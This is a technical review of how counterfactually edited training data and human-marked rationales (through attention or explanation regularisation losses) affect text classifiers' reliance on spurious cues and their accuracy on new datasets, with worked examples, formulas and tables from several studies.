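A short beer review labelled positive for smell might read "Wonderful aroma of funk and grass. Overall a crisp, drinkable beer." A label-flipping edit changes the rationale so that the aroma is "stale and faint", keeps the closing sentence, and changes the label to negative. Most articles call the resulting text a counterfactual. A label-preserving edit keeps the rationale and the label but changes the rest, for example to "Overall a dull beer that I didn't finish".

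Suppose there are 100 reviews, half of them positive, and the closing line agrees with the score in 90. Of the 50 reviews with a favourable closing line, 45 are positive. Adding a label-flipped copy of each, with the closing line unchanged, adds 45 negative reviews and 5 positive ones, so a favourable line now appears equally often with each label. Label-preserving copies with randomly chosen closing lines weaken the correlation more slowly.

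| Training data | Favourable line, positive score | Favourable line, negative score | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original reviews | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| With one label-flipped copy of each | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| With one label-preserving copy of each | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| With nine label-preserving copies of each | 270 | 230 | 54% |

(One label-preserving copy is enough to reach 50 percent if the editor always reverses the closing line.)

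If the rewritten smell passages are as reliable as the originals, the smell passage still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the score. The closing line alone now leaves one bit, and adding it to the smell passage no longer reduces the uncertainty. The ordinary MMI criterion therefore selects the smell passage. The editor's knowledge of which passage is about smell breaks the tie.

### Reviews edited by people

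Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit about 2,500 IMDB film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Some replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars", and others put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

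Testing on the edited reviews showed how much simple classifiers relied on words the workers had not changed. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0 percent on original test reviews and 51.0 percent on their edited versions. BERT was less affected, scoring 87.4 percent on the originals and 82.2 percent on the edited versions. The linear classifier had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers left such words in place, so the words no longer predicted the label when the original and edited reviews were combined.

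To test accuracy under domain shift, Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 1,700 originals plus their edited versions with training on 3,400 originals. The edited data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five types of classifier on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. For BERT, the gains were 5.1, 3.6 and 4.1 points. However, the two training sets were matched in size but not in cost. Film reviews with ratings are nearly free, and Kaushik and colleagues did not report how accurate a classifier trained on all 19,000 available originals would be in the new domains.

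They also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, changing either the premise or the hypothesis. A classifier that read only hypotheses scored 69.0 percent on SNLI after training on the original data. After training on edited pairs alone, it scored 32.4 percent, slightly less than it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

Two workers who edited the same review often changed different words. The overlap between their edits (shared positions as a fraction of all positions that either changed) averaged 25.5 percent, and 16.2 percent for the longest reviews. So one worker's edit, though enough to change the label, may leave much of the evidence untouched.

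### Noise in the rationale and in the rest

The edits also mark which tokens people considered relevant, which allows a more direct test of whether those tokens carry the signal that transfers. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, begin with a linear model. A hidden common cause affects both the real evidence $x_1$ and a spurious feature $x_2$, and the label depends only on $x_1$. If the classifier measures $x_1$ with an error of variance $s$, and every other variance and coefficient is 1, linear regression gives the two features the weights

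$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}.$$

With perfect measurement, the spurious feature gets no weight. At $s = 3$, both features get a weight of one third. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement error. Noise in the rationale should therefore make the network rely more on the rest of the text and reduce its accuracy most in new domains.

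They tested this by replacing words in the 1,707 training reviews with random ones, either in the spans that workers had edited or everywhere else. They left the test reviews unchanged and balanced the test sets from other domains, so chance is 50 percent. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training reviews | Film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
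| Linear classifier, unchanged | 87.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| Linear classifier, rationale replaced | 76.7 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Linear classifier, rest replaced | 78.0 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT, unchanged | 87.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT, rationale replaced | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT, 30% of the rest replaced | 86.9 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 85.1 |
| BERT, all of the rest replaced | 71.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

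The linear classifier gives the clearest result. Without the rationale, it still classified 76.7 percent of film reviews correctly, so the remaining words predict sentiment within that collection, but its accuracy on Yelp was close to chance. When the rationale was intact and everything else was noise, accuracy fell by 9.8 points on film reviews but rose in all three new domains.

BERT also needed the rationale to transfer. Replacing 30 percent of the other words helped slightly on Amazon and Yelp, but replacing all of them lowered accuracy everywhere. One likely reason is that the rationale is a small part of a review, so BERT was then learning from mostly random words. Rationale classifiers work differently, blanking the other tokens in both training and testing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rationale tokens carry the signal that transfers, but it doesn't show that a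 pretrained classifier does better when given only those tokens.

The choice of tokens mattered. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced the tokens to which a network paid most attention, the linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp fell only to 75.9 percent, compared with 51.5 for the human edits. Results were less clear with a second collection of longer film reviews, in which people had highlighted the evidence. There the linear classifier lost 16.9 points on Yelp from noise in the rationale and 14.6 from noise in the rest. Longformer, a pretrained model for long texts, lost 26.4 and 3.9. (The article calls the last figure a gain, but its table shows a loss.)

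In natural language inference, adding noise to the rationale lowered BERT's accuracy on one part of MultiNLI from 75.6 to 53.3 percent, while adding noise to the other tokens lowered it to 70.8 percent. The sentence pairs had at least ten rationale tokens each and often few others, so noise in the rationale destroyed more text.

Using random words is a crude way to edit a text while preserving its label. *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method for small labelled datasets that uses more careful edits, which keep the marked tokens and vary the rest. The survey *Even if Explanations* (2023) lists the method among "semi-factual" approaches, which are based on statements such as "even if the closing line had been unkind, the smell score would still be positive".

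### Letting the selector choose what to edit

Early attempts to automate label-flipping edits worked less well than paying people to make them. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried four style-transfer programs, which rewrite positive text as negative or vice versa. BERT was less accurate on Amazon reviews when trained with any of the programs' edits than when trained with the same number of unedited reviews. Training it with human edits gave higher accuracy than using any of the programs in every domain. Such programs may also change sentiment about the wrong thing, such as a beer's taste when the label is about its smell.

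Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, use a rationale classifier to decide where to edit, without any human marks:

1. Train an ordinary selector and predictor with MMI.
2. For each review, remove the selected 10 percent of tokens and flip the label.
3. Fill the gap with a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their surroundings. There is one such model for each label.
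4. Train a new selector and predictor on the original and edited reviews together.

The language models in step 3 are trained to produce edited reviews that the first classifier gives the new label and that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. In one beer review, a mild smell with "a bit of grain" became caramel malt and toffee that "dominate the nose", and the text about taste stayed the same.

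The obvious difficulty is that the first selector makes the mistakes the method is supposed to correct. Suppose it picks the closing line instead of the smell passage in a share $\alpha$ of reviews. The edit then reverses the closing line and leaves the smell passage with the wrong label. Plyler and colleagues calculate the probabilities in the combined data as

$$P^a(Y \mid X_1) = \alpha P(Y) + (1-\alpha)P(Y \mid X_1),$$

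$$P^a(Y \mid X_2) = (1-\alpha)P(Y) + \alpha P(Y \mid X_2).$$

If both passages are right 90 percent of the time and the selector errs in 20 percent of reviews, the smell passage becomes 82 percent reliable and the closing line 58 percent. The edits make the real evidence somewhat less reliable but reduce the reliability of the spurious evidence much more, so the next selector can distinguish them more easily. At an error rate of 50 percent, the two passages remain equally reliable.

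Plyler and colleagues count the edits as useful only if they remove more information from the closing line than from the smell passage. If the closing line is a less reliable predictor of the label to begin with, there is less information to remove. When it predicts the label correctly in 70 percent of reviews, the error rate has to stay below about 10 percent for the edits to be useful.

On beer reviews with their natural correlations between aspects, the precision of the rationales rose from 56.3 to 67.8 percent for look, from 45.4 to 61.8 for smell and from 35.0 to 41.2 for palate. Precision also rose for hotel location, from 26.1 to 39.8. On decorrelated reviews for look, where there was little to correct, it fell from 86.9 to 82.8. Rewriting the rationale without changing the label did not produce the same gains on the correlated reviews, so extra data alone doesn't explain them. Replacing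 words with dictionary antonyms made precision much worse in most cases.

Better rationales did not consistently raise accuracy. On the correlated beer data, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.1 to +2.3 points. Plyler and colleagues measured it on development reviews with the same correlations as the training data, so these figures do not measure accuracy under distribution shift.

### When repeated edits help and when errors compound

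If the second selector is better than the first, it can choose the spans for another round of edits. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, repeat the process until the selector stops improving. Their selector picks one sentence from each review, and they replace it with a sentence selected from another review with the opposite label. Each round edits the original reviews, so bad edits from earlier rounds do not remain in the data.

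They also try to explain why editing helped in the earlier study, even though its first selectors made more errors than the theory allowed. For example, in the review "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic.", the selector might wrongly pick the taste sentence, which then happens to be replaced with "It smells terrible". The new review contradicts itself, but it does less harm than one that says the taste is terrible, because it still pairs a bad smell with a negative label.

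Let $\beta$ be the share of inserted sentences that are about the right aspect. In Plyler and Chi's revised formulas, $(1-\alpha+\beta)/2$ replaces $1-\alpha$. But their convergence argument assumes that $\beta = 1-\alpha$, which makes the formulas the same as before. In that case, some edits repair a bad selection, but equally many replace a correctly selected smell sentence with one about taste. Editing helps only if the inserted sentences are more reliable than the selections. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, raising $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the reliability of the two passages from 78 and 62 percent to 82 and 58. Plyler and Chi aim for this by inserting only sentences from the tenth of reviews that the model classified most confidently and correctly.

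Repetition can also make selection worse. If the first selector is wrong in 60 percent of reviews and the passages start out equally reliable, one round with $\beta = 1-\alpha$ leaves the smell passage 66 percent reliable and the closing line 74 percent reliable. The next selector is then more likely to pick the closing line, and further rounds remove the remaining information from the smell passage. Plyler and Chi prove that errors shrink towards the level expected without any spurious signal if the error rate starts below a threshold, but that the process settles on the wrong passage if it starts above. The threshold depends on how informative each passage is and on the amount of data. A developer without human marks can't measure the error rate directly.

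The table gives the percentage of selected sentences that people had marked, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Look | Smell | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 47.5 | 56.0 | 23.1 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| One round of edits | 62.9 | 77.8 | 24.7 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| Repeated rounds | 66.6 | 93.6 | 37.6 | 88.0 | 74.0 | 56.0 |

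The result for smell is very good and consistent (standard deviation 2.8). For palate, more than three quarters of selections were wrong at the start, and the final score varied by 21 points between runs, as expected if some runs started above the threshold. On artificial restaurant reviews, two of three runs settled on sentences about food and the third on sentences about another aspect.

Editing doesn't prevent degeneration either. In most cases, Plyler and Chi saw selectors begin to pick the first sentence for one label and a later sentence for the other. They discarded any version of the model in which the positions of the selected sentences differed too much between labels.

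### Edits that cover only part of the evidence

Pairing each example with an edited copy that has a different label stops the closing line from predicting the label, but it does the same to any real evidence that the editor leaves unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a picture caption about two children eating pizza. An editor turns the hypothesis that the two children "are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels. A classifier trained on such pairs can learn to compare verbs and ignore numbers, and then fail on a hypothesis about three children.

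Joshi and He prove for a linear model that incomplete edits can be worse than none. When real and spurious features are equally strong, they say edits must change at least 77 percent of the real signal, measured by the squared distance between the class averages, to avoid doing harm. Deriving the threshold from their stated definitions gives 50 percent instead. With either threshold, always editing the same small part of the evidence does harm.

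To test this, they sorted the crowd workers' SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. Training on edits that only insert words gave 79.3 percent accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9 percent after training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. But it gave only 55.0 percent on edits that change a negation, compared with 69.3 percent for the ordinary pairs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, however, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

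With all edit types combined, edited data helped transfer from SNLI to MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full training set, BERT scored 60.2 percent with edits and 59.7 with the same number of ordinary examples, while RoBERTa scored 70.0 with edits and 73.8 without. Joshi and He suggest that a model with more pretraining can already learn from the varied but rare evidence in ordinary examples, so a narrow set of edits helps it less.

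The edits also strengthened the negation shortcut, because "no" and "not" predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the originals. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7 percent after training with the edits and 63.3 percent after training without them. High word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment.

These results are compatible with the gains in sentiment classification. A long film review usually expresses its verdict in several places, and a worker who reverses the label has to change most of them, whereas changing one word is enough in a one-line hypothesis. Incomplete edits are a particular problem for a rationale selector because it learns to pick the words that workers tend to change and to drop other words that a correct prediction sometimes needs.

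### Edits written by language models

Later work tries to make edits more varied or to control where they occur. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make more than minimal changes to the review. They report that this improves sentiment classification both within and outside the training domain, in some settings more than human edits do. *SALAD* (2025) identifies the parts of speech that most affect a classifier's accuracy and uses a language model to change words of those types. This may leave out the same evidence every time, the problem Joshi and He describe.

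A more specific solution to the negation problem is to edit only the premise. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, the language model gpt-5-mini rewrites the premise until the unchanged hypothesis needs a different label. A hypothesis containing "nobody is" then appears once as a contradiction and once with another label, so the phrase can't predict either label. Two language models check each edit, and the method discards any they disagree on. The classifier, a small model called ELECTRA, then trains on 14,631 such pairs, mixed with a fresh sample of ordinary data in each pass to stop it from forgetting the original task.

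The share of test pairs in which the classifier got both versions right rose from 63.5 to 81.0 percent. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI was 88.4 percent, a percentage point lower than before. But the same procedure produced the 468 test pairs, using phrases from the same kind of list. The gain therefore shows that the classifier relies less on those phrases, but doesn't show that it transfers better to new kinds of text.

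Poor edits are still harmful even when a modern model writes them. *Macro* (2026) compares several methods of editing data, all using the language model Gemma3-12B, on two multilingual classification datasets. Its own method improved accuracy on both, while a simpler one lowered it by 0.8 and 2.2 percent. These tests used ordinary data, where edits can help only a little.

Before training on edited texts, a developer can repeat the count from the beginning of this section for each frequent token, separately for the original and edited data. A suspected spurious token should be split more evenly between the labels in the edited data. If a word such as "not" becomes less evenly split, the editors probably used it to flip the label. If a word that people would mark as evidence becomes evenly split, the editors probably left part of the rationale unchanged.

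## Training with rationales marked by people

When a worker edits a review to flip its label, the edits show which words count as evidence. Developers can get this information directly by asking annotators to highlight the words that support each label. Training can then penalise a full-text classifier for scoring the highlighted words too low. Researchers call this explanation regularisation, or attention regularisation if the scores are attention weights.

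### The added loss

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, use the four-word example "I hate this movie", in which an annotator has marked "hate". In each layer, BERT mixes every token's vector with those of the other tokens, and the attention weights set the proportions. The prediction comes from a special classification token, so that token's attention weights in the last layer give each word a rough score. The training loss is

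$$L = L_c + \lambda L_r,$$

where $L_c$ is the usual cross-entropy, $L_r$ measures the mismatch between the scores and the human marks, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The marks for the four words are (0, 1, 0, 0), while attention weights are positive and sum to 1. Herrewijnen and colleagues convert the marks with a softmax, which gives "hate" a target of $e/(e+3) = 0.475$ and the other words 0.175 each. Suppose BERT's weights are 0.125, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.25. The common choices for $L_r$ then have these values:

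| Loss | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average squared distance from the target | 0.006 |
| Absolute error | Average distance from the target | 0.075 |
| KL divergence | Difference between the two distributions | 0.047 |
| Attention mass | Weight on unmarked words, divided by text length | 0.156 |
| Order loss | Shortfall of marked words against the top unmarked word | 0 |

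The order loss is zero because "hate" already has the highest weight. The others would still raise it.

The softmax target becomes very weak in long texts. The film reviews in these experiments average 489 tokens, of which annotators marked 33. For a review of that size, a classifier that matches the target exactly puts only 16 percent of its attention on the marked tokens, compared with 7 percent if attention were spread evenly. Other researchers divide each mark by the number of marked tokens, which gives a target with all the attention on those tokens.

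### Unmarked words stay visible

Even a perfect match would not turn BERT into a rationale classifier, because it still reads all four words, in training and in use. The added loss changes how the model weighs the text but doesn't prevent any token from affecting the label. (Marks can also train a selector that hides the rest of the text, which matters most when someone inserts irrelevant sentences.)

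Some designs look more like selection than they are. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects moral content in text, trains a selector on human marks and mixes its scores with the encoder's own attention weights:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{base}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{rat}}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. Since the encoder has already processed the full text, unmarked words can influence the result even if $\alpha$ is 1.

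### Accuracy on new datasets

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared six losses and three ways of scoring tokens, using three kinds of out-of-distribution test. The first is an unseen dataset for the same task. The second is a contrast set, in which people have slightly edited test examples to change their meaning. A model gets credit only if it classifies the original and all its edits correctly. The third is a functional test, which uses template sentences to check one ability, such as handling negation or typing errors.

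For sentiment, they trained BigBird, a model that can process long texts, on the short film-review extracts in SST. The table gives percentages for the baseline and three of the 18 combinations. "Gradient" scores a token by multiplying its vector by the gradient of the output.

| Added loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
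| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 81.3 |
| Gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Gradient, squared error | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 78.1 |

No version significantly improved accuracy on SST, but several did on the other datasets. Absolute error was the best loss overall for sentiment, while no loss was consistently best for language inference. Adding the order loss with gradient scores raised the MultiNLI F1 of a model trained on SNLI from 46.2 to 55.3. On functional tests, gradient scores reduced the failure rate for both tasks, while attention gave mixed results.

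The ranking of losses is less certain than it looks from these averages, because each average comes from three training runs. Joshi, Chan and colleagues also tested Huber loss, which by their definition is exactly half the squared error when scores lie between 0 and 1. Replacing squared error with Huber loss therefore only halves the effective $\lambda$. Yet with the third scoring method, a trained scoring module, accuracy on Yelp was 82.3 percent with squared error and 89.9 percent with Huber loss.

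They also replaced the human marks with marks on every word from a sentiment list. With gradient scores and absolute error, this gave 94.1 percent on Yelp and 95.8 on the long film reviews, about the same as the human marks. A word list costs almost nothing and may contain fewer words peculiar to one collection. But it did worse on most of the functional tests, where such a list is little help with a sentence whose meaning depends on "not".

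### Training a selector and a classifier together

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains a separate selector alongside the classifier. The selector scores every token and picks the highest-scoring share, and the classifier processes the full text, the selected tokens and the remainder. Training uses four losses: one for predicting the label, one for matching the human marks, one for keeping the label predictable from the selected tokens, and one for making it harder to predict from the remainder. An approximate gradient passes through the selection step, so the selector and classifier can adapt to each other.

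The explanation losses improved the rationales enormously. On SNLI, F1 against human marks rose from 25.4 to 79.2 percent. The selected tokens also became much closer to sufficient for the classifier's prediction. Accuracy did not improve:

| Test data | Without explanation losses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| MultiNLI | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| HANS | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| MultiNLI contrast set, labels changed | 82.7 | 82.1 |

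The abstract of *REFER* reports better accuracy than other methods, both within and outside the training distribution. This comparison, which isolates the explanation losses, instead shows small decreases. Learning to pick the words that people mark did not reduce reliance on word overlap in HANS.

### Whether the model relies on the marked words

A classifier can reach a low attention loss without changing what it uses to predict. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested for this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* by training with one attribution method and examining the trained classifier with others. They used BigBird and SST again, with absolute error and 15 training runs per version.

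Their measure of agreement is the AUC, the chance that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50 percent means no relation. Training with the usual combined loss on last-layer attention raised the AUC of the attention weights from 35.6 to 78.6 percent. With DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through all the layers, the AUC was 57.5 percent before training with this loss and 57.8 percent after. Agreement with the human marks improved only in the top layer. The layers below, whose attention the loss did not measure, went on combining the words much as before.

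Ferreira and colleagues then forced the model to rely on the marked rationales by minimising the classification loss subject to a strict limit on the explanation loss. They also used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of every layer and so makes it harder for the model to rely on other tokens undetected. This raised the DecompX score to 81.3. The table compares classification F1 for the three versions.

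| Training | DecompX AUC | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention loss added | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout with strict limit | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

The version that improved accuracy on datasets other than SST relied on marked words about as much as before, and the version that relied on them more was less accurate on every dataset. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on plausible words doesn't explain the gains. The strict limit lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on SST and only 1.5 to 2.5 on the other datasets, so it seems to make classification harder in general rather than harm transfer in particular. The marks may partly explain these results, since a program derived them from phrase-level sentiment labels and they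 cover nearly half of each extract. The results might differ with long reviews and sparse marks.

The gains were also smaller than in *ER-TEST*. On the long film reviews, the attention loss added 2.1 points over 15 runs, compared with 6.3 points of accuracy over three runs in the earlier paper. Much of the average improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly.

A developer would like to identify those runs in advance, but Ferreira and colleagues found that F1 on SST did not predict F1 on the new datasets. Neither did agreement with human marks, whether measured on SST or on the new datasets. On this evidence, a developer who picks the run with the most convincing rationales has no reason to expect better accuracy on other datasets.

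### Random tokens instead of human marks

If the added loss helps without making the model rely on the marked words, the choice of words may not matter. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this with a control that earlier studies had left out. For each training text, they randomly selected as many tokens as people had marked, using unmarked ones where possible. They then trained the model as if people had marked the random tokens.

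They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, for sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a comment is for or against a topic). They trained on 100, 200 or about 500 examples, or the full set, and also tested on other datasets for each task. The table shows F1 on Yelp for BERT trained on film reviews, with KL divergence as the added loss.

| Film reviews in training | No added loss | Human marks | Random tokens |
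|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1,472 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With 500 reviews, random tokens produce nearly all of the very large improvement that appears to come from the added loss. With the full training set, the added loss brings no further improvement. Random tokens often did as well as human marks across the experiments, but human marks did better in some settings. With squared error and 100 reviews, for example, human marks gave 0.68 on Yelp and random tokens gave 0.42. Another control, which spread attention evenly over all tokens, performed about the same as no added loss.

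Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the added loss acts as noise that hinders overfitting. To check, they shuffled the training labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Without the added loss, BERT began to memorise the labels after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With it, neither model fitted the shuffled labels, and the training curves looked much alike whether the tokens were marked by people or chosen at random.

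This explanation fits the small datasets best, where some ordinary runs failed to learn even the original task. The loss can also do harm. When DeBERTa trained on all 1,472 film reviews, squared error with human marks lowered F1 on consumer product reviews from 0.64 to 0.35, and using random tokens in place of the human marks lowered it to the same level.

(The published in-domain BERT tables for SST and hate speech contain identical figures, so at least one must be a copying error. The comparisons here don't use them.)

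*ER-TEST* had no random-token control, so some of its gains may have the same cause.

### Punctuation that gives away the label

To test whether human marks steer a model away from a particular cue, which domain shift doesn't show, Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a punctuation cue in a chosen share of 500 film reviews. In positive reviews, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark. In negative reviews, they changed every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark. One test set had the same cue, one had it flipped, and one was clean. The random-token control never picked exclamation or question marks, so it too directed attention away from the cue.

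| Model and loss | Reviews altered | Test set | No added loss | Human marks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, squared error | 25% | Flipped | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| BERT, squared error | 25% | Clean | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| BERT, squared error | 75% | Flipped | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BERT, squared error | 75% | Clean | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | 25% | Flipped | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
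| DeBERTa, absolute error | 25% | Clean | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | 75% | Flipped | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, absolute error | 75% | Clean | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The BERT results with 75 percent of reviews altered are the most informative. Without the added loss, BERT had learned so little besides punctuation that its F1 on clean reviews was only 0.55. Human marks raised this to 0.83, while random tokens hardly changed it. In this setting, human marks also beat random tokens with all of the five losses except order loss. But F1 on the flipped set stayed near zero, because BERT still predicted from the punctuation whenever it was present, even though it had also learned the real evidence.

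A rationale classifier could not have made that second mistake if its rationale had left out the punctuation. Training with the marks gave BERT better evidence to use in texts without the cue, but the cue was still in its input when a text contained it.

DeBERTa's improvement on the flipped set, from 0.51 to 0.73, looks more impressive and is less certain. It comes from three runs with standard deviations of about 0.25, which makes the difference roughly one standard error. With order loss, random tokens scored 0.74 and human marks 0.71. (With squared error, the published DeBERTa results for human and random tokens are identical in every column, so they can't help decide the matter.)

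After-the-fact explanations did not reveal the change in behaviour. SHAP scores, which estimate how much each token contributed to a prediction, matched the human marks about equally well before and after the change.

### Which marks are useful for training

If marks sometimes help, a developer would want to know in advance which ones. An obvious test is whether a classifier can predict the label from the marked words alone. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, studied this using the standard measure of sufficiency,

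$$\mathrm{suff}(X) = q(y \mid X) - q(y \mid Z),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $X$ the full text and $Z$ the marked tokens. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on the full text and 0.9 on the rationale, the value is −0.1. Confusingly, a lower value means a more sufficient rationale.

Kamp and colleagues added an attention loss based on words people had marked to four models, and trained each on 14 versions of six datasets, with three runs each. The average F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations, but only ten of those improvements were consistent according to a resampling test: five for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. The largest gain they discuss came when models had to recognise arguments about topics absent from training. BERT's F1 on these topics was 1.14 times as high with the marks as without them, compared with 1.01 times on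 familiar topics. ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo did not gain on the new topics. BERT's gain may not depend on which words people marked, since the study had no control that used random tokens instead.

Sufficiency didn't predict which datasets would benefit. For BERT the correlation had the expected direction (−0.49, where higher values mean less sufficient), but with only six datasets it could easily be chance. For individual texts, however, models tended to be right more often when the marked words were less sufficient. In the task where BERT gained most, its accuracy was 62 points higher on the tenth of texts with the least sufficient marked words than on the tenth with the most sufficient.

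Part of that result follows from the formula. A value of 0.8 is possible only if the full-text probability of the correct label is at least 0.8, and a value of −0.8 only if that probability is at most 0.2. Texts with high values are therefore ones that the model already classifies correctly. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure describes how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and is a poor guide to how useful marks are.

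They also compared two ways of combining several annotators' marks on hate speech. Keeping every word that any annotator marked mostly worked better than keeping only the words that all of them marked. The stricter rule probably leaves out real evidence, which the loss then trains the model to ignore. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares yes-or-no marks with graded ones, which avoid the need to choose one rule for every word.

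### How many texts to mark

Joshi, Chan and colleagues found that marking 5 percent of the SST training examples, about 350, could be enough. The best strategy was to mark the examples in which an ordinary model's highest token scores were lowest, meaning that no word stood out.

| Examples with marks | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| 5%, random | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
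| 5%, no word stands out | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 15%, random | 90.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| All | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

Marking 15 percent of the examples gave worse results than marking 5 percent or none, which is strange, and the most likely reason is variation between runs. On the functional tests, marks improved results only when all the examples had them. For *REFER*, training with half the marks produced rationales about as plausible as training with all of them, while using fewer than 10 percent made little difference.

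Marking evidence also takes time that annotators could spend labelling. Crowd workers took 141 seconds to label an SST extract, 110 seconds to mark the evidence for a known label, and 263 seconds to do both. Starting from 1,000 labelled examples, Joshi, Chan and colleagues found that half an hour of marking helped about as much on new datasets as 24 hours of labelling. But half an hour covers only 16 extracts, so the comparison needs repeating with more runs before anyone uses it to plan a budget. With 48 hours of annotation, labels alone scored 77.1 percent on the contrast set, marks alone 73.4 percent, and the two together 78.7 percent.

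Some examples give people nothing to mark, such as a harmless post that contains no evidence of hate. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) therefore applies its squared-error loss only to offensive or hateful posts that have marks. Using an empty set of marks as a target would train the model to treat every word in a harmless post as irrelevant.

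### Setting λ and running the control

A value of $\lambda$ that works with one loss can be useless with another. For an untrained BERT on film reviews, the squared-error loss is about 0.0000008 and the attention-mass loss 0.99, while the cross-entropy for two equally likely classes is 0.69. With $\lambda$ at 1, squared error would have practically no effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore calculate both losses before training and use their ratio $b = L_c/L_r$ to put them on the same scale:

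$$L = L_c + \lambda b L_r.$$

The best $\lambda$ still varied from 0.1 to over 100. For BERT with squared error, it fell from 61.4 with 100 film reviews to 0.1 with 1,472. *X-MuTeST* (2026), on hate speech, instead weights the attention loss by $\alpha$ and the classification loss by $1-\alpha$. Its $\alpha$ values of 0.6 and 0.7 correspond to $\lambda$ values of 1.5 and 2.3, but one can't carry them over to another model without knowing the scale of the losses.

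Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, train about 30 versions of a model with different weights on an added loss, and the developer chooses one from the resulting curve of accuracy against plausibility. The loss doesn't require attention weights, and it falls when the model scores the correct class higher on the marked words than on random words from the same text. For a small BERT-like model on hate speech, the version with the most plausible explanations gained 1.1 points of agreement with human marks and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. A simpler word-count model gained 7.0 points and lost 9.4. The curve helps developers decide how much accuracy to give up for plausibility, but it doesn't predict accuracy under a distribution shift.

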